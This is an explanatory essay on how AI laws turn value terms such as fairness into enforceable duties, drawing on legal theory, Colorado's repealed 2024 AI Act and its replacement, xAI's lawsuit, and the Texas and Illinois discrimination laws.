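# How legislatures turn value language about AI into enforceable legal duties

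## From a value word to a legal duty

In the 2020s governments began to regulate artificial intelligence (AI), and many of their laws and orders rest on words such as fairness, truth, social benefit and national values. These are value terms, words that name something good but give no way of measuring it. Lawmakers use several drafting methods to give them content. Colorado's legislature imposed a duty of reasonable care, the European Union (EU) left much of the detail of its AI Act to technical standards bodies, and China's standard-setters used banks of test questions. The methods differ mainly in who decides what a term means and when, which determines whether engineers can design systems to meet the law.

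No regulator could fine anyone under a law that said only "AI systems shall be fair." An AI system has no money and no legal personality, so the law must bind a person, such as the developer who built the system or the bank that uses it. It must also specify an enforcer and a penalty. Drafters routinely add these, but defining "fair" is harder.

*Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) examines a similar requirement, that a loan approval system treat applicants fairly whatever their financial background. Fair treatment might concern approval rates, wrongful refusals or something else. "Financial background" might cover income, employment history or place of residence, any of which can be a proxy for ethnicity. According to the paper, a well-specified requirement states whom it protects, which traits should not count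 against them, which data a decision-maker may justifiably use even where the result disadvantages a protected group, and which notion of fairness applies.

The definition of fairness is the hardest to settle, because the possible definitions conflict. Ramadan and colleagues cite the dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts whether an offender will reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica showed that its error rates were unequal across groups. Northpointe, its developer, answered that COMPAS was fair because it satisfied other measures, including predictive parity, which holds when predictions of reoffending are correct equally often for each group.

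Equal error rates and equal approval rates can conflict, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay. A lender with perfect foresight approves exactly those people. It makes no errors for either sex, but approves women at two-thirds the rate of men. To equalise the approval rates, it would have to refuse 20 men who would repay, lend to 20 women who would not, or do some of each. A legislature that writes only "fair" leaves somebody else to choose between equal error rates and equal approval rates.

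### Where the word stands

Whether a value term binds anyone depends first on its place in the text. An operative clause commands, forbids or permits something. A preamble or purpose clause explains why the lawmakers acted but creates no duties. The numbered paragraphs in the preamble to an EU law are called recitals. *Recital 27* of the EU AI Act lists "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness" among seven principles that it describes as non-binding. Long before the AI Act, the European Court of Justice held in *Case C-162/97* that a preamble "has no binding legal force" and cannot justify departing from the provisions that follow it.

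When an operative clause is ambiguous, European judges read the recitals to find its purpose, so a value word in a recital can still influence how they interpret an existing duty. American courts generally treat a statute's opening findings and purposes the same way. Anyone reading an AI law should therefore check whether a value term appears in the operative clauses before drawing conclusions from it. Peter Davis and Sebastian Schwemer did this for the AI Act and found that the recitals mention fairness but the Act places no fairness requirement on companies or systems (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law*, 2026).

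### Rules and standards

Once a value term is in an operative clause, someone has to decide what it requires, either before people act or afterwards. Legal theorists call a command a rule if its content is fixed in advance ("drive under 60") and a standard if a judge fills it in afterwards ("drive reasonably"). Standards in this sense are different from the technical standards discussed below, which are documents written by engineers.

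In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow compared the two by cost. Rules cost more to create, because somebody has to study the problem and settle the answer. Standards cost more to use, because each person must guess what a judge will later decide, and the judge must then work it out. The choice therefore depends heavily on how often the law applies. Suppose a precise rule costs $2 million to write and a vague clause costs $100,000, and a company pays $50 to look up the rule or $10,000 for a lawyer's opinion on the clause. The rule is cheaper overall once 191 companies need an answer. Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow a rule if they can find out cheaply what it requires than to follow a standard whose content is settled only after they have acted.

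Kaplow also distinguishes when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. A statute can list a dozen factors for a court to weigh and still be a standard, because nobody knows the outcome until the court has weighed them. A speed limit is a rule, even though it is crude, because the limit is set in advance.

Legislatures cannot write rules for everything common, even when cost favours doing so. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), using the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is debatable whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. General words have what Hart called "a core of settled meaning", surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases in which someone must take responsibility for a decision that the word does not dictate. "Fair" works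 the same way. A lender that refuses applicants because of their race is clearly unfair. Ramadan and colleagues describe a less clear case from 2016, in which Amazon's delivery software excluded some neighbourhoods with African American communities from a free-delivery service, although it did not use customers' ethnicity.

Lon Fuller, replying to Hart in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), argued that one cannot apply a word, even in its core cases, without asking what the rule is for. Suppose local patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is far from clear that the rule against vehicles should keep it out. The objection bears on any attempt to replace "fair" with a formula, since a company may satisfy the formula and defeat its purpose, or fail it while doing nothing objectionable, as the lender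 with perfect foresight does.

Hart took up the problem again in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law* and traced it to two handicaps. Lawmakers do not know all the situations that will arise, so they have not decided what they want in the ones they failed to foresee. If they fix a word's meaning anyway, they settle future cases "in advance, but also in the dark". Rules work well when one easily recognised feature outweighs nearly everything else about a case. Hart's example is killing, which legislatures can forbid with a few exceptions instead of imposing a duty of "due respect for human life". No one has found such a feature for fairness in lending.

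### Who supplies the missing detail

Hart described two solutions, and legislatures use both. One is to impose a variable standard, such as reasonable care, and let courts decide afterwards what it required. People must conform before anyone has officially defined the standard, and may learn from a judge that they have already broken it. The other is delegated rulemaking, in which the legislature states a general aim and instructs an agency or official to write the binding detail. Hart's examples of such aims are a "fair rate" for an industry's charges and a "safe system" of work. The legislature can withhold penalties until the agency has specified what counts as fair or safe in each industry.

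The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes how American federal agencies turn a statute's words into rules. The agency publishes a proposed rule, typically gives the public at least 30 days to comment, reviews the comments, and publishes a final rule with its reasons. The final rule normally takes effect no sooner than 30 days later and binds people as a statute does. A federal appeals court wrote in 1987 that "the agency stands in the place of Congress and makes law." Agencies have technical expertise that legislators lack, but critics object that agency staff answer less directly to voters. Congress can narrow an agency's freedom by writing more precise instructions. If it writes only "fair", the agency makes most of the policy, though courts can set aside a rule that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's powers.

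The US Constitution requires a law to be definite enough for ordinary people to understand what it prohibits and to give officials enough guidance to prevent arbitrary enforcement. Courts apply this void-for-vagueness doctrine less strictly to civil laws than to criminal ones, and even in criminal cases they set a high bar for striking a law down, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025).

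Some laws that rely on value words have still failed the test. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law against charging any "unjust or unreasonable rate" for necessities. That wording is close to Hart's "fair rate", but the law had no agency to say in advance what rate was fair. The doctrine also applies to regulators. In 2012 the Court ruled for the broadcasters Fox and ABC because the federal communications regulator had not given them fair notice that it could treat fleeting expletives and momentary nudity as indecent. The Congressional Research Service suggests that drafters either list what a term covers or punish only people who acted with a stated kind of knowledge or intent.

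### Statutes, executive orders and technical standards

The legal force of a value term also depends on the kind of document that contains it. A statute, passed by a legislature, can bind companies and individuals directly. An executive order, a written directive from the US president, has legal effect only if it draws on a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president, and a later president can generally revoke it (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*). Such orders mostly govern officials and agencies, and they usually affect private individuals "only indirectly", in the words of a congressional committee quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Proclamations*. For example, President Truman's 1948 order on "equality of treatment and opportunity" in the armed services was addressed to the military.

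For AI companies, the indirect route is mainly government purchasing. The president instructs agencies to buy only systems with certain properties, the agencies write those properties into their contracts, and a company that wants the contract accepts them. A company that sells nothing to the government can usually ignore these requirements. A contractor that breaks the terms typically faces a contractual remedy, such as losing the contract, rather than a fine.

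A technical standard is a specification that a recognised standards body adopts for repeated use. The European Union (2024), in its regulation on standardisation, defines a standard as something "with which compliance is not compulsory". Standards can still gain great legal weight through a rebuttable presumption, a legal assumption that stands unless the other side disproves it. In the EU, this presumption applies to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies adopt at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It takes effect only after the Commission has found that the finished standard meets the law and has had a reference to it published in the EU's Official Journal. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 40*, high-risk AI systems that conform to the standard are then "presumed to be in conformity" with the requirements it covers. The European Commission's *General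 FAQ* explains that public authorities carry the burden of disproving conformity. A company may comply in another way, but it must then make its own case that it has met the law. Most companies will probably follow the standard because it is cheaper, which gives the people who write it considerable practical power over what the value term means.

### Testable and trainable requirements

A duty can be enforceable without being measurable. Courts have held people liable for careless driving for generations without a metric of care. An engineer needs something more exact, which can be called a testable requirement. It fixes five things:

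- what is measured;
- on which data or prompts (a prompt is the text a user gives a model);
- by which metric;
- with what pass mark;
- who judges.

In that form, the lending example reads, "Over all applications received in a calendar year, a lender shall approve women at no less than nine-tenths of the rate at which it approves men, as calculated by an auditor whom the regulator licenses." The auditor measures the lender's decisions to approve or refuse a year's applications. The metric is the women's approval rate divided by the men's, and the pass mark is 0.9. Without the pass mark, the clause would only oblige the lender to produce a number. Without the calendar year, the lender could choose its best month, and without a designated judge, each side would hire its own expert. A duty with all five parts can be checked, but it may still be unwise. The lender with perfect foresight, whose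 ratio was 0.67, would violate this one.

Whether developers can build towards the duty depends on how they make models. A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. To train it, a developer chooses a quantity, called the loss, that measures how badly the model is doing. The developer computes the loss on a batch of examples, works out in which direction to adjust each parameter to reduce it, makes a small change in that direction, and repeats the cycle many thousands of times. In symbols, each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, η is a small step size, and ∇L(θ) is the slope of the loss L.

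A legal target can enter the loss directly. The lender's developer might minimise

L = (prediction error) + λ × (men's approval rate − women's approval rate)²,

where λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a smaller gap. (In practice the approval rates have to be averages of predicted probabilities, since a yes-or-no decision has no useful slope.) The clause about nine-tenths contains no λ. The developer tries several values and keeps a model that passes with some margin.

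Language models are usually trained in two broad stages. They first learn to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. Developers then have the model answer prompts, a grader (a person, a computer program or another model) scores the answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. To train for "truthful" or "fair" answers this way, somebody must turn the word into a score that the grader can give repeatedly at a reasonable price.

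Evaluation is simpler. The developer keeps the parameters fixed, runs the model on examples it kept out of training, computes the metric and compares the result with the pass mark. It uses separate examples because a model can do well on cases it has already seen and badly on new ones. Since an evaluation may happen only once before release, the developer can use slow and expensive judges, such as a panel of lawyers who read the answers.

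A trainable requirement must therefore meet a sixth condition, that developers can compute its measure often enough during development to guide training. The approval-rate clause nearly meets it. The lender will not have this year's applications until the year is over, but it can compute the same ratio on last year's as often as it likes and hope that the new applicants are similar. A clause under which a panel of officials marked 500 of a model's answers each year against a published pass mark would also be testable. But the developer could train only against an imitation of the panel, such as a second model trained on the officials' past marks, and would not learn how accurate the imitation was until the panel next met.

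## Fairness as a duty of reasonable care: Colorado's law and its repeal

Colorado was the first US state to pass a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as a wrong and required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from it, rather than commanding them to be fair. Reasonable care is one of Hart's variable standards, but no Colorado court had the chance to decide what it required under this law. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in April 2026, and in May the legislature voted to replace it with one that contains no general duty to avoid discrimination.

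### What the 2024 law counted as discrimination

The definition covered any use of an AI system that results in "an unlawful differential treatment or impact" on people because of their race, sex, age, disability, religion, limited English or another protected trait. Differential treatment means treating someone differently because of the trait. Differential impact means that a neutral practice disadvantages one group more than others. For example, a hiring tool that marks applicants down for long commutes may reject more people from an ethnic group whose members mostly live far from the office.

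The law's definition of algorithmic discrimination covered only "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact, meaning those that some other law already forbids. The drafters therefore did not have to decide how large a difference is too large. To find that limit, a developer had to consult employment law for a hiring tool and lending law for a credit model. Under those laws, the answer often depends on whether the employer or lender had a good business reason for the practice, which a developer selling the same tool to 200 customers can hardly know.

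The legislature exempted private clubs and allowed companies to run a system solely to test it for discrimination without the test itself counting against them. A company could also use AI for the sole purpose of expanding a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". For example, an employer could use software to find and invite qualified people from groups that rarely apply. The wording covers widening the pool but does not mention choosing from it, a distinction that mattered once xAI sued.

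The duties applied only to high-risk systems, meaning those that made a "consequential decision" or were a "substantial factor" in making one. A decision was consequential if it significantly affected a Colorado resident's access to, or terms for, education, employment, lending, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. The legislature defined "substantial factor" loosely, so that an AI output qualified if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome. A manager who consulted a software score before rejecting an applicant was probably using a high-risk system, even if the score did not change the decision.

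The law exempted calculators, spell-checkers and spreadsheets. It also exempted chatbots that gave consumers information, as long as their use policies prohibited discriminatory or harmful content. Any of these tools lost the exemption if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one.

### Reasonable care and the documents that earned a presumption

The law applied to developers and deployers (the businesses that use a system on people). Both had to "use reasonable care" to protect consumers from "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks of algorithmic discrimination. A developer's duty covered only risks from uses it had intended and contracted for. The duty was to begin on February 1, 2026, but the legislature later postponed it to June 30.

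A duty of care differs from a ban because it governs conduct. A lender whose system turned out to discriminate would not have broken the law if it had taken sensible precautions, while a careless lender could have broken it before harming anyone. The phrase comes from negligence law, where judges ask what a reasonable person would have done. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put that question as an inequality. Someone is careless if

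B < P × L,

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the harm.

A hypothetical developer could have repaired its faulty hiring tool for $40,000. If there was a 5% chance that the fault would unlawfully cost applicants $2 million in wages, the expected loss was $100,000, and skipping the repair was careless under Hand's formula. At a 1% chance, the expected loss was $20,000, and skipping it was reasonable. Colorado did not write the formula into its law, and courts do not always use it. A developer would also struggle to estimate the chance of unlawful harm, because it depends on how a judge would classify a disparity under another statute.

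The legislature offered companies a way to reduce this uncertainty. If the attorney general sued, the court would presume that a company had taken reasonable care, provided that the company had complied with its section of the law and with any rules the attorney general had made. (Read literally, the condition was circular, since each section includes the duty of care itself. A court would presumably have taken it to mean the paperwork that follows.)

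A developer had to give its customers a summary of the training data, a description of the system's known or foreseeable limitations and discrimination risks, and instructions for monitoring it. It also had to describe how it had evaluated the system for performance and for "mitigation of algorithmic discrimination" before selling it. It had to publish a statement on its website explaining how it managed discrimination risks. If it discovered that a system in use had caused or probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its known customers.

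Deployers had more duties. Each needed a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of a recognised framework, such as the one published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They had to assess a system's impact at least once a year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. They also had to tell people beforehand that AI would play a part in a decision about them. Anyone who received an unfavourable decision could see the reasons, correct wrong data and appeal, to a human reviewer where feasible. Businesses with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from most of the paperwork if they met certain conditions.

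In Kaplow's terms, the duty of care was a standard and the documentation requirements were rules, since a company could at least know in advance whether it had completed the documents. The documents did not have to show any particular result. The attorney general could still rebut the presumption, and the company's own files might have been the best evidence. If an impact assessment recorded a large gap between groups and the company did nothing about it, the company would have had trouble arguing that it had used reasonable care.

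A company that broke the law had a defence if it could prove that it had found and cured the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) or internal review, and that it otherwise followed a recognised risk framework.

Only the attorney general could enforce the law, and could make rules to implement it but did not have to. The law listed subjects for those rules: documentation, notices, risk programmes, impact assessments, and the conditions for the presumption and the defence. The list did not include how to measure discrimination, though a bold attorney general might have set a metric under the general power to make rules "as necessary".

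Of the five parts of a testable requirement, Colorado's law clearly specified only who judges, with the attorney general bringing cases and courts deciding them. It named differences between protected groups in consequential decisions as the thing to measure, but only partly specified them. It left the data, the metric and the pass mark open.

Suppose the hiring tool, run on one customer's applications from last year, recommends 30% of the men and 24% of the women. The law didn't specify whether the developer should test on last year's applicants, pool applications from all its customers, or write test résumés. It also didn't specify whether to compare all applicants or only the qualified ones, the kind of choice that divided the two sides over COMPAS. Nor did it specify whether a gap of six percentage points was too large. Deployers had to report "any metrics used" to evaluate a system's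 performance and limitations, but they chose the metrics.

### xAI's suit

On April 9, 2026, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court. The company asked for a permanent order against enforcement of the Colorado AI Act, according to HR Dive. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* summarises xAI's four constitutional claims as vagueness, compelled speech, unequal treatment and interference with interstate commerce. On April 24 the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* describes this as the Trump administration's first move in court to limit state regulation of AI.

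In its complaint, quoted in Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*, xAI alleges that the law fails to adequately define "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination". It argues that this vagueness "invites arbitrary enforcement" because one official enforces the law. Colorado could reply that the statute defines the first two phrases at length. The third appears only in an exception, where it can only reduce a company's liability. The law is also civil, which makes a vagueness challenge harder to win. xAI is right that a developer could not tell from the text which disparities are unlawful. But companies face much the same difficulty in avoiding disparate impact under existing employment law, so the vagueness claim looks like the weakest of the four.

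In its compelled-speech claim, xAI treats a model's answers as the company's expression. Its complaint accuses Colorado of trying to "embed the State's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems". xAI alleges that compliance would mean "redesigning, retraining, or constraining the Grok model", for instance by re-weighting its training data, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. It also objects to having to publish statements about how it reduces bias.

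According to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, xAI relies on two Supreme Court decisions. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court treated a social media platform's selection of posts for its feed as expression. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), which arose from another Colorado anti-discrimination law, the Court held that the state could not force a designer to make wedding websites for same-sex couples.

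The state has a good answer to xAI's free speech objection as it applies to Grok itself. The law did not cover a chatbot that answers questions under a suitable use policy unless it became a substantial factor in a consequential decision, and refusing someone a loan is not ordinarily speech. The legislature also wrote that the law imposes no obligation that adversely affects freedom of speech, but that clause is of limited use because a company would have to guess which duties it cancels. The required public statements are more vulnerable to a free speech challenge. Courts often let governments require businesses to disclose facts, but xAI could argue that describing its "risks of algorithmic discrimination" means accepting the state's view of what discrimination is.

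The equal protection claim challenges the exception for diversity. When a government classifies people by race, courts demand a compelling reason and a close fit between the reason and the measure. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) reports xAI's argument that the exception creates a race-based double standard without such a reason. The Justice Department goes further, contending in the filing quoted by Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* that the law "compels AI developers and deployers to discriminate" because it requires them to prevent the "risk" of unequal outcomes between groups.

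Colorado could answer that the duty concerned only unlawful outcomes, and that a developer who equalised results by favouring one race would be engaging in differential treatment, which the same definition forbids. The exception allowed companies to widen a pool but gave nobody a preference within it. A court that objected to the exception might also strike it and leave the rest in place.

Even so, the Justice Department has identified a real engineering problem. The loss function in the lending example penalises the gap between men's and women's approval rates, so the developer must know each past applicant's sex during training. The finished model can assess new applicants without that information. Whether such training counts as treating people differently because of sex is a hard legal question, and a ruling on it would have mattered well beyond Colorado.

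Finally, xAI argues that Colorado was regulating business in other states. The company is organised in Nevada, with headquarters in California and no offices in Colorado, yet the law would apply whenever a system affected a Colorado resident. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, which implies limits on the states. Under one test, a state law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits, and xAI says that having to retrain a national model is such a burden.

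The state could point out that the law bound only companies doing business in Colorado and protected only its residents. The Supreme Court also rejected a similar challenge in 2023 to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farmers were in other states.

The court has not ruled on any of the four arguments. xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser jointly asked it to suspend the case's deadlines and cancel a hearing because the legislature might change the law. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung then issued a stay protecting companies from investigation and penalties for any alleged violation up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported on October 8 that the litigation was continuing. Once the repeal takes effect, the court will probably have nothing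 left to block unless xAI redirects its claims at the new law.

### The replacement

The legislature introduced and passed the new bill within twelve days. *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) records that the Senate passed it 34 to 1, the House passed it 57 to 6, and the governor signed it on May 14, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Read literally, the two statutes therefore mean that the 2024 duties have been in force since June 30, 2026, although the stay prevents their enforcement. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) calls the old law "never implemented", which is accurate in practice.

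The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) does not mention algorithmic discrimination. It also removes the duty of reasonable care and the mandatory impact assessments and risk programmes, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026). The new law concerns "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT), meaning technology that processes personal data and produces output used in decisions about individuals. The law covers these systems when they are used to "materially influence" a consequential decision.

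The developer of a covered system must give each deployer:

- a statement of intended uses and known harmful uses;
- the categories of data used in training, as far as it knows them;
- the system's known limitations and risks;
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review;
- notice of material updates.

A landlord who uses a tenant-scoring system, for example, is a deployer and must post or give clear notice that the system plays a part before using the score. If the landlord then turns an applicant down, the landlord must explain the decision and the system's role in it in plain language within 30 days. The applicant can ask how to correct wrong data and can request human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained and have authority to overturn the decision, and must consider the primary evidence and not "default to the system output".

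Weiser's office enforces these duties. Until 2030, if the office thinks a violation can be fixed, it must first give the company 60 days to fix it, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

Discrimination remains illegal under Colorado's older laws, and completing the new act's paperwork is no defence. When a covered system contributed to the discrimination, the act requires courts to divide liability between developer and deployer according to their relative fault. A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the system as the developer had intended, marketed or contracted for and the system materially influenced the decision. If a court awarded a rejected tenant $100,000 and found the developer 30% at fault, the developer would owe $30,000 and the landlord $70,000. The act also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discriminatory acts,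 so a powerful software vendor cannot make its customers absorb the whole loss.

### The argument over "non-de minimis"

The new law applies only if a system materially influences a decision. The system's output must be a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than negligible, and must also affect the outcome. The legislature left the attorney general to clarify the phrase, and the attorney general's office published draft rules on August 11, 2026. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two competing readings.

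Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if it has a "trifling, trivial, or incidental impact" on the outcome, and it doesn't become de minimis just because other factors matter more. Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it is "not a substantial factor", as may be the case when independent information played "a significantly larger role". Standard 2 gives "substantial factor" a much narrower meaning than the older law, which defined the phrase so broadly that any output capable of altering the outcome could qualify.

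A hiring manager sees that software has scored an applicant 41 out of 100, then reads the résumé, interviews the applicant for an hour and decides against hiring. The employer is probably covered under Standard 1, because a low score seen before an interview is hardly trivial, but probably not under Standard 2, because the interview counted for far more. If the manager had 400 applications and read only the 20 with the highest scores, the employer would be covered under either standard for the other 380, because nobody looked at anything but their scores.

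Under both drafts, a score or recommendation about a person is presumed to materially influence a decision if the decision-maker reviewed it and the outcome was consistent with it, unless the deployer proves otherwise. Under Standard 1, an employer could rebut this presumption by showing, for example, that the manager recorded a judgment before seeing the score. Under Standard 2, it could show that a manager with the necessary knowledge and authority independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the result. The Standard 2 conditions closely resemble California's new test for human involvement, as Zweifel-Keegan describes it. California's rules, which also take effect on January 1, cover only systems whose output replaces human involvement in the decision.

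The Department of Law chose Standard 2 in an interim draft of October 6. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, welcomed the choice but objected to the presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote that it "conflates correlation with causation", since a reviewer can trigger it by independently reaching the tool's conclusion. The objection has merit, because such agreement can be common. If a tool recommends rejecting 70% of applicants and a manager who ignores it also rejects 70%, they will agree 58% of the time by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The argument for the presumption is that the employer, not the applicant, holds the evidence about what the manager did. An easy way to rebut it, such as a dated note, would reduce the harm from false alarms.

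The rules were still in draft at the public hearing on October 26. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups complained that they had too little time to comply, while the privacy organisation EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules. The law requires final rules on disclosures and consumer rights by January 1, 2027, and Crenshaw expected them only shortly before that date. Crenshaw was also unimpressed by the department's assurance that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", since the department is not bound by it later.

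### What a developer could test under each law

Under the 2024 law, a developer could have measured the gap between groups' approval rates or error rates and trained the model to reduce either, but no result on these or other fairness tests would have established that the system was lawful. Testing was still worthwhile because the developer had to describe its evaluation to customers, and because finding and curing a problem through adversarial testing could supply a defence. A developer that found discrimination in a system already on the market had to report itself, but avoiding tests for that reason was a poor strategy because the duty of care also covered risks the developer should have foreseen.

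Much of the 2026 law is easy to check, but almost none of the checks concern fairness. An auditor can confirm that a notice exists, that a letter went out within 30 days and that the company kept its records for three years. These requirements cover the company's paperwork, so changing the model's parameters would not satisfy them.

Two duties do come close to regulating the system's behaviour. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require deployers to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision. "Credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough, but a reference to internal policy would not. A developer can test whether such reasons are true of its model by changing an applicant's length of employment and checking whether the model's output changes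 as the explanation implies. It could run that test throughout development, and might choose a simpler model to pass it more easily. But the draft sets no minimum accuracy for explanations.

The law also bans reviewers from defaulting to the software's output. An employer might find that its reviewers agreed with the software in 990 of 1,000 appeals, which could mean that the software is good or that nobody is really reviewing the cases. Adding cases with deliberately wrong scores would help to distinguish the two, since an attentive reviewer should catch them. The law sets no passing score for this test either.

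The switch from "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks to "known" ones weakens developers' incentive to test for discrimination, because a developer that never tests has fewer known risks to disclose. The Department of Law evidently saw the problem and asked in its August notice whether developers should have to disclose any tests they ran and the results, and to say so if they ran none. The draft rule on developers' duties published with the notice contains no such requirement. Adding one would not define fairness, but it would at least let buyers avoid untested systems.

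A developer still has a reason to test for fairness, since a court dividing fault in a discrimination suit would probably ask what the developer knew about its system and what it did to find out. The relevant test depends on whether the underlying law covers unequal effects or only intentional discrimination. Texas and Illinois took opposite positions on this in their AI laws.

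## Discrimination judged by effect or by intent

Laws that took effect in Texas and Illinois on January 1, 2026 forbid AI discrimination. A company breaks the Texas law only if it intends to discriminate. An employer can break the Illinois law unknowingly, because that law applies to the software's effects on people. California's rules on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, also cover unintended effects, and they make an employer's testing, or its failure to test, relevant evidence.

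American law has long judged discrimination both by effect and by intent. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high school diploma and aptitude tests for its better jobs. The requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers, and the company could not show that the requirements predicted job performance. Congress later wrote this disparate-impact rule into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination. Intent is harder to prove. In 1979 the Court upheld Massachusetts's preference for veterans in civil service jobs, although more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. It said that a government intends to discriminate if it adopts a policy at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, and not merely "in spite of" it.

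### The Texas ban

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149) forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class". The protected traits include race, sex, age, religion and disability. A disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself to demonstrate an intent to discriminate", so a gap between groups can only support other evidence of intent.

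An earlier bill, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact", the phrase Colorado used. The *Bill Analysis* of HB 149 still cites testimony that unchecked AI systems may inadvertently perpetuate bias, but the enacted ban does not cover inadvertent bias. Texas already prohibited intentional discrimination, so the law firm Fisher Phillips regards the ban as little more than a clarification. The ban does add penalties aimed at AI, and it applies to developers who make no hiring decisions themselves.

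The Act bans systems that impair constitutional rights only if impairing them was the developer's "sole intent". The discrimination clause omits "sole", so a company that wanted both to save money and to keep out older workers would probably still violate it. The legislature exempted insurers that are subject to separate discrimination rules, and it treats federally insured banks as compliant if they follow banking law. It also overrode city ordinances on the use of AI, so Austin could not add its own effect test.

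Only the attorney general can sue under the Act. The office must first notify the company, and it cannot sue if, within 60 days, the company cures the violation, documents the cure and changes its internal policies as needed. Otherwise the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation, $80,000 to $200,000 for each incurable one, and $2,000 to $40,000 a day for a continuing one. The legislature did not specify how to count violations. If a tool unlawfully rejected 400 applicants, a court that found one curable violation could impose as little as $10,000, while a court that found 400 would have to impose at least $4 million.

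A defendant is not liable if someone else used its system in a prohibited way, or if it discovered the violation through feedback, testing (including adversarial testing) or state agency guidelines. Discovery through internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with NIST's risk framework for generative AI or another recognised framework. On a literal reading, following a framework is therefore a condition of the internal review defence, not a defence in itself.

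These defences fit an intent ban awkwardly, because a test can reveal that a model rejects too many women, but a company hardly needs one to learn what it intended. They make more sense for a large company whose head office finds that one team rigged a tool to discriminate. Colorado's 2024 law required a company to cure what it found. The Texas defence mentions only discovery, though a judge would probably be reluctant to excuse a company that found deliberate discrimination and did not stop it. The Act also presumes that defendants used reasonable care "as required under this chapter", but the chapter contains no such duty. The phrase may be left over from an earlier draft.

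### Finding intent behind a model

The Texas ban binds "a person", so the attorney general must show what the people who built or deployed the system intended. The clearest evidence would be the training objective. A loss function that rewarded a model for giving older applicants lower scores would leave little doubt about their intent, but few companies would write one.

An employer's instructions to a language model are a likely source of evidence of discriminatory intent, because employers can now write them in ordinary English. "Prefer recent graduates" might express a preference for current skills or for young people. If a manager adopted that wording after a lawyer objected to "nobody over 40", the two versions together are strong evidence of intent to exclude older applicants. The motive for a choice about training data can also be unclear. A developer might remove graduates of women's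 colleges from the training examples because the records are incomplete, or because it has noticed that they raise women's scores. The resulting model could be the same either way, and the reason might appear only in the developer's messages.

Once a complaint arrives through an official website, the attorney general can demand descriptions of a system's purpose, training data, inputs and outputs, along with the metrics the company uses and the limitations it knows about. The list doesn't include prompts and messages, so the attorney general would have to seek them as "other relevant documentation". The website is for complaints by consumers, and the Act's definition of a consumer excludes people acting in an employment context. Read literally, a job applicant rejected by a screener may not be entitled to file the complaint that allows the attorney general to make these demands.

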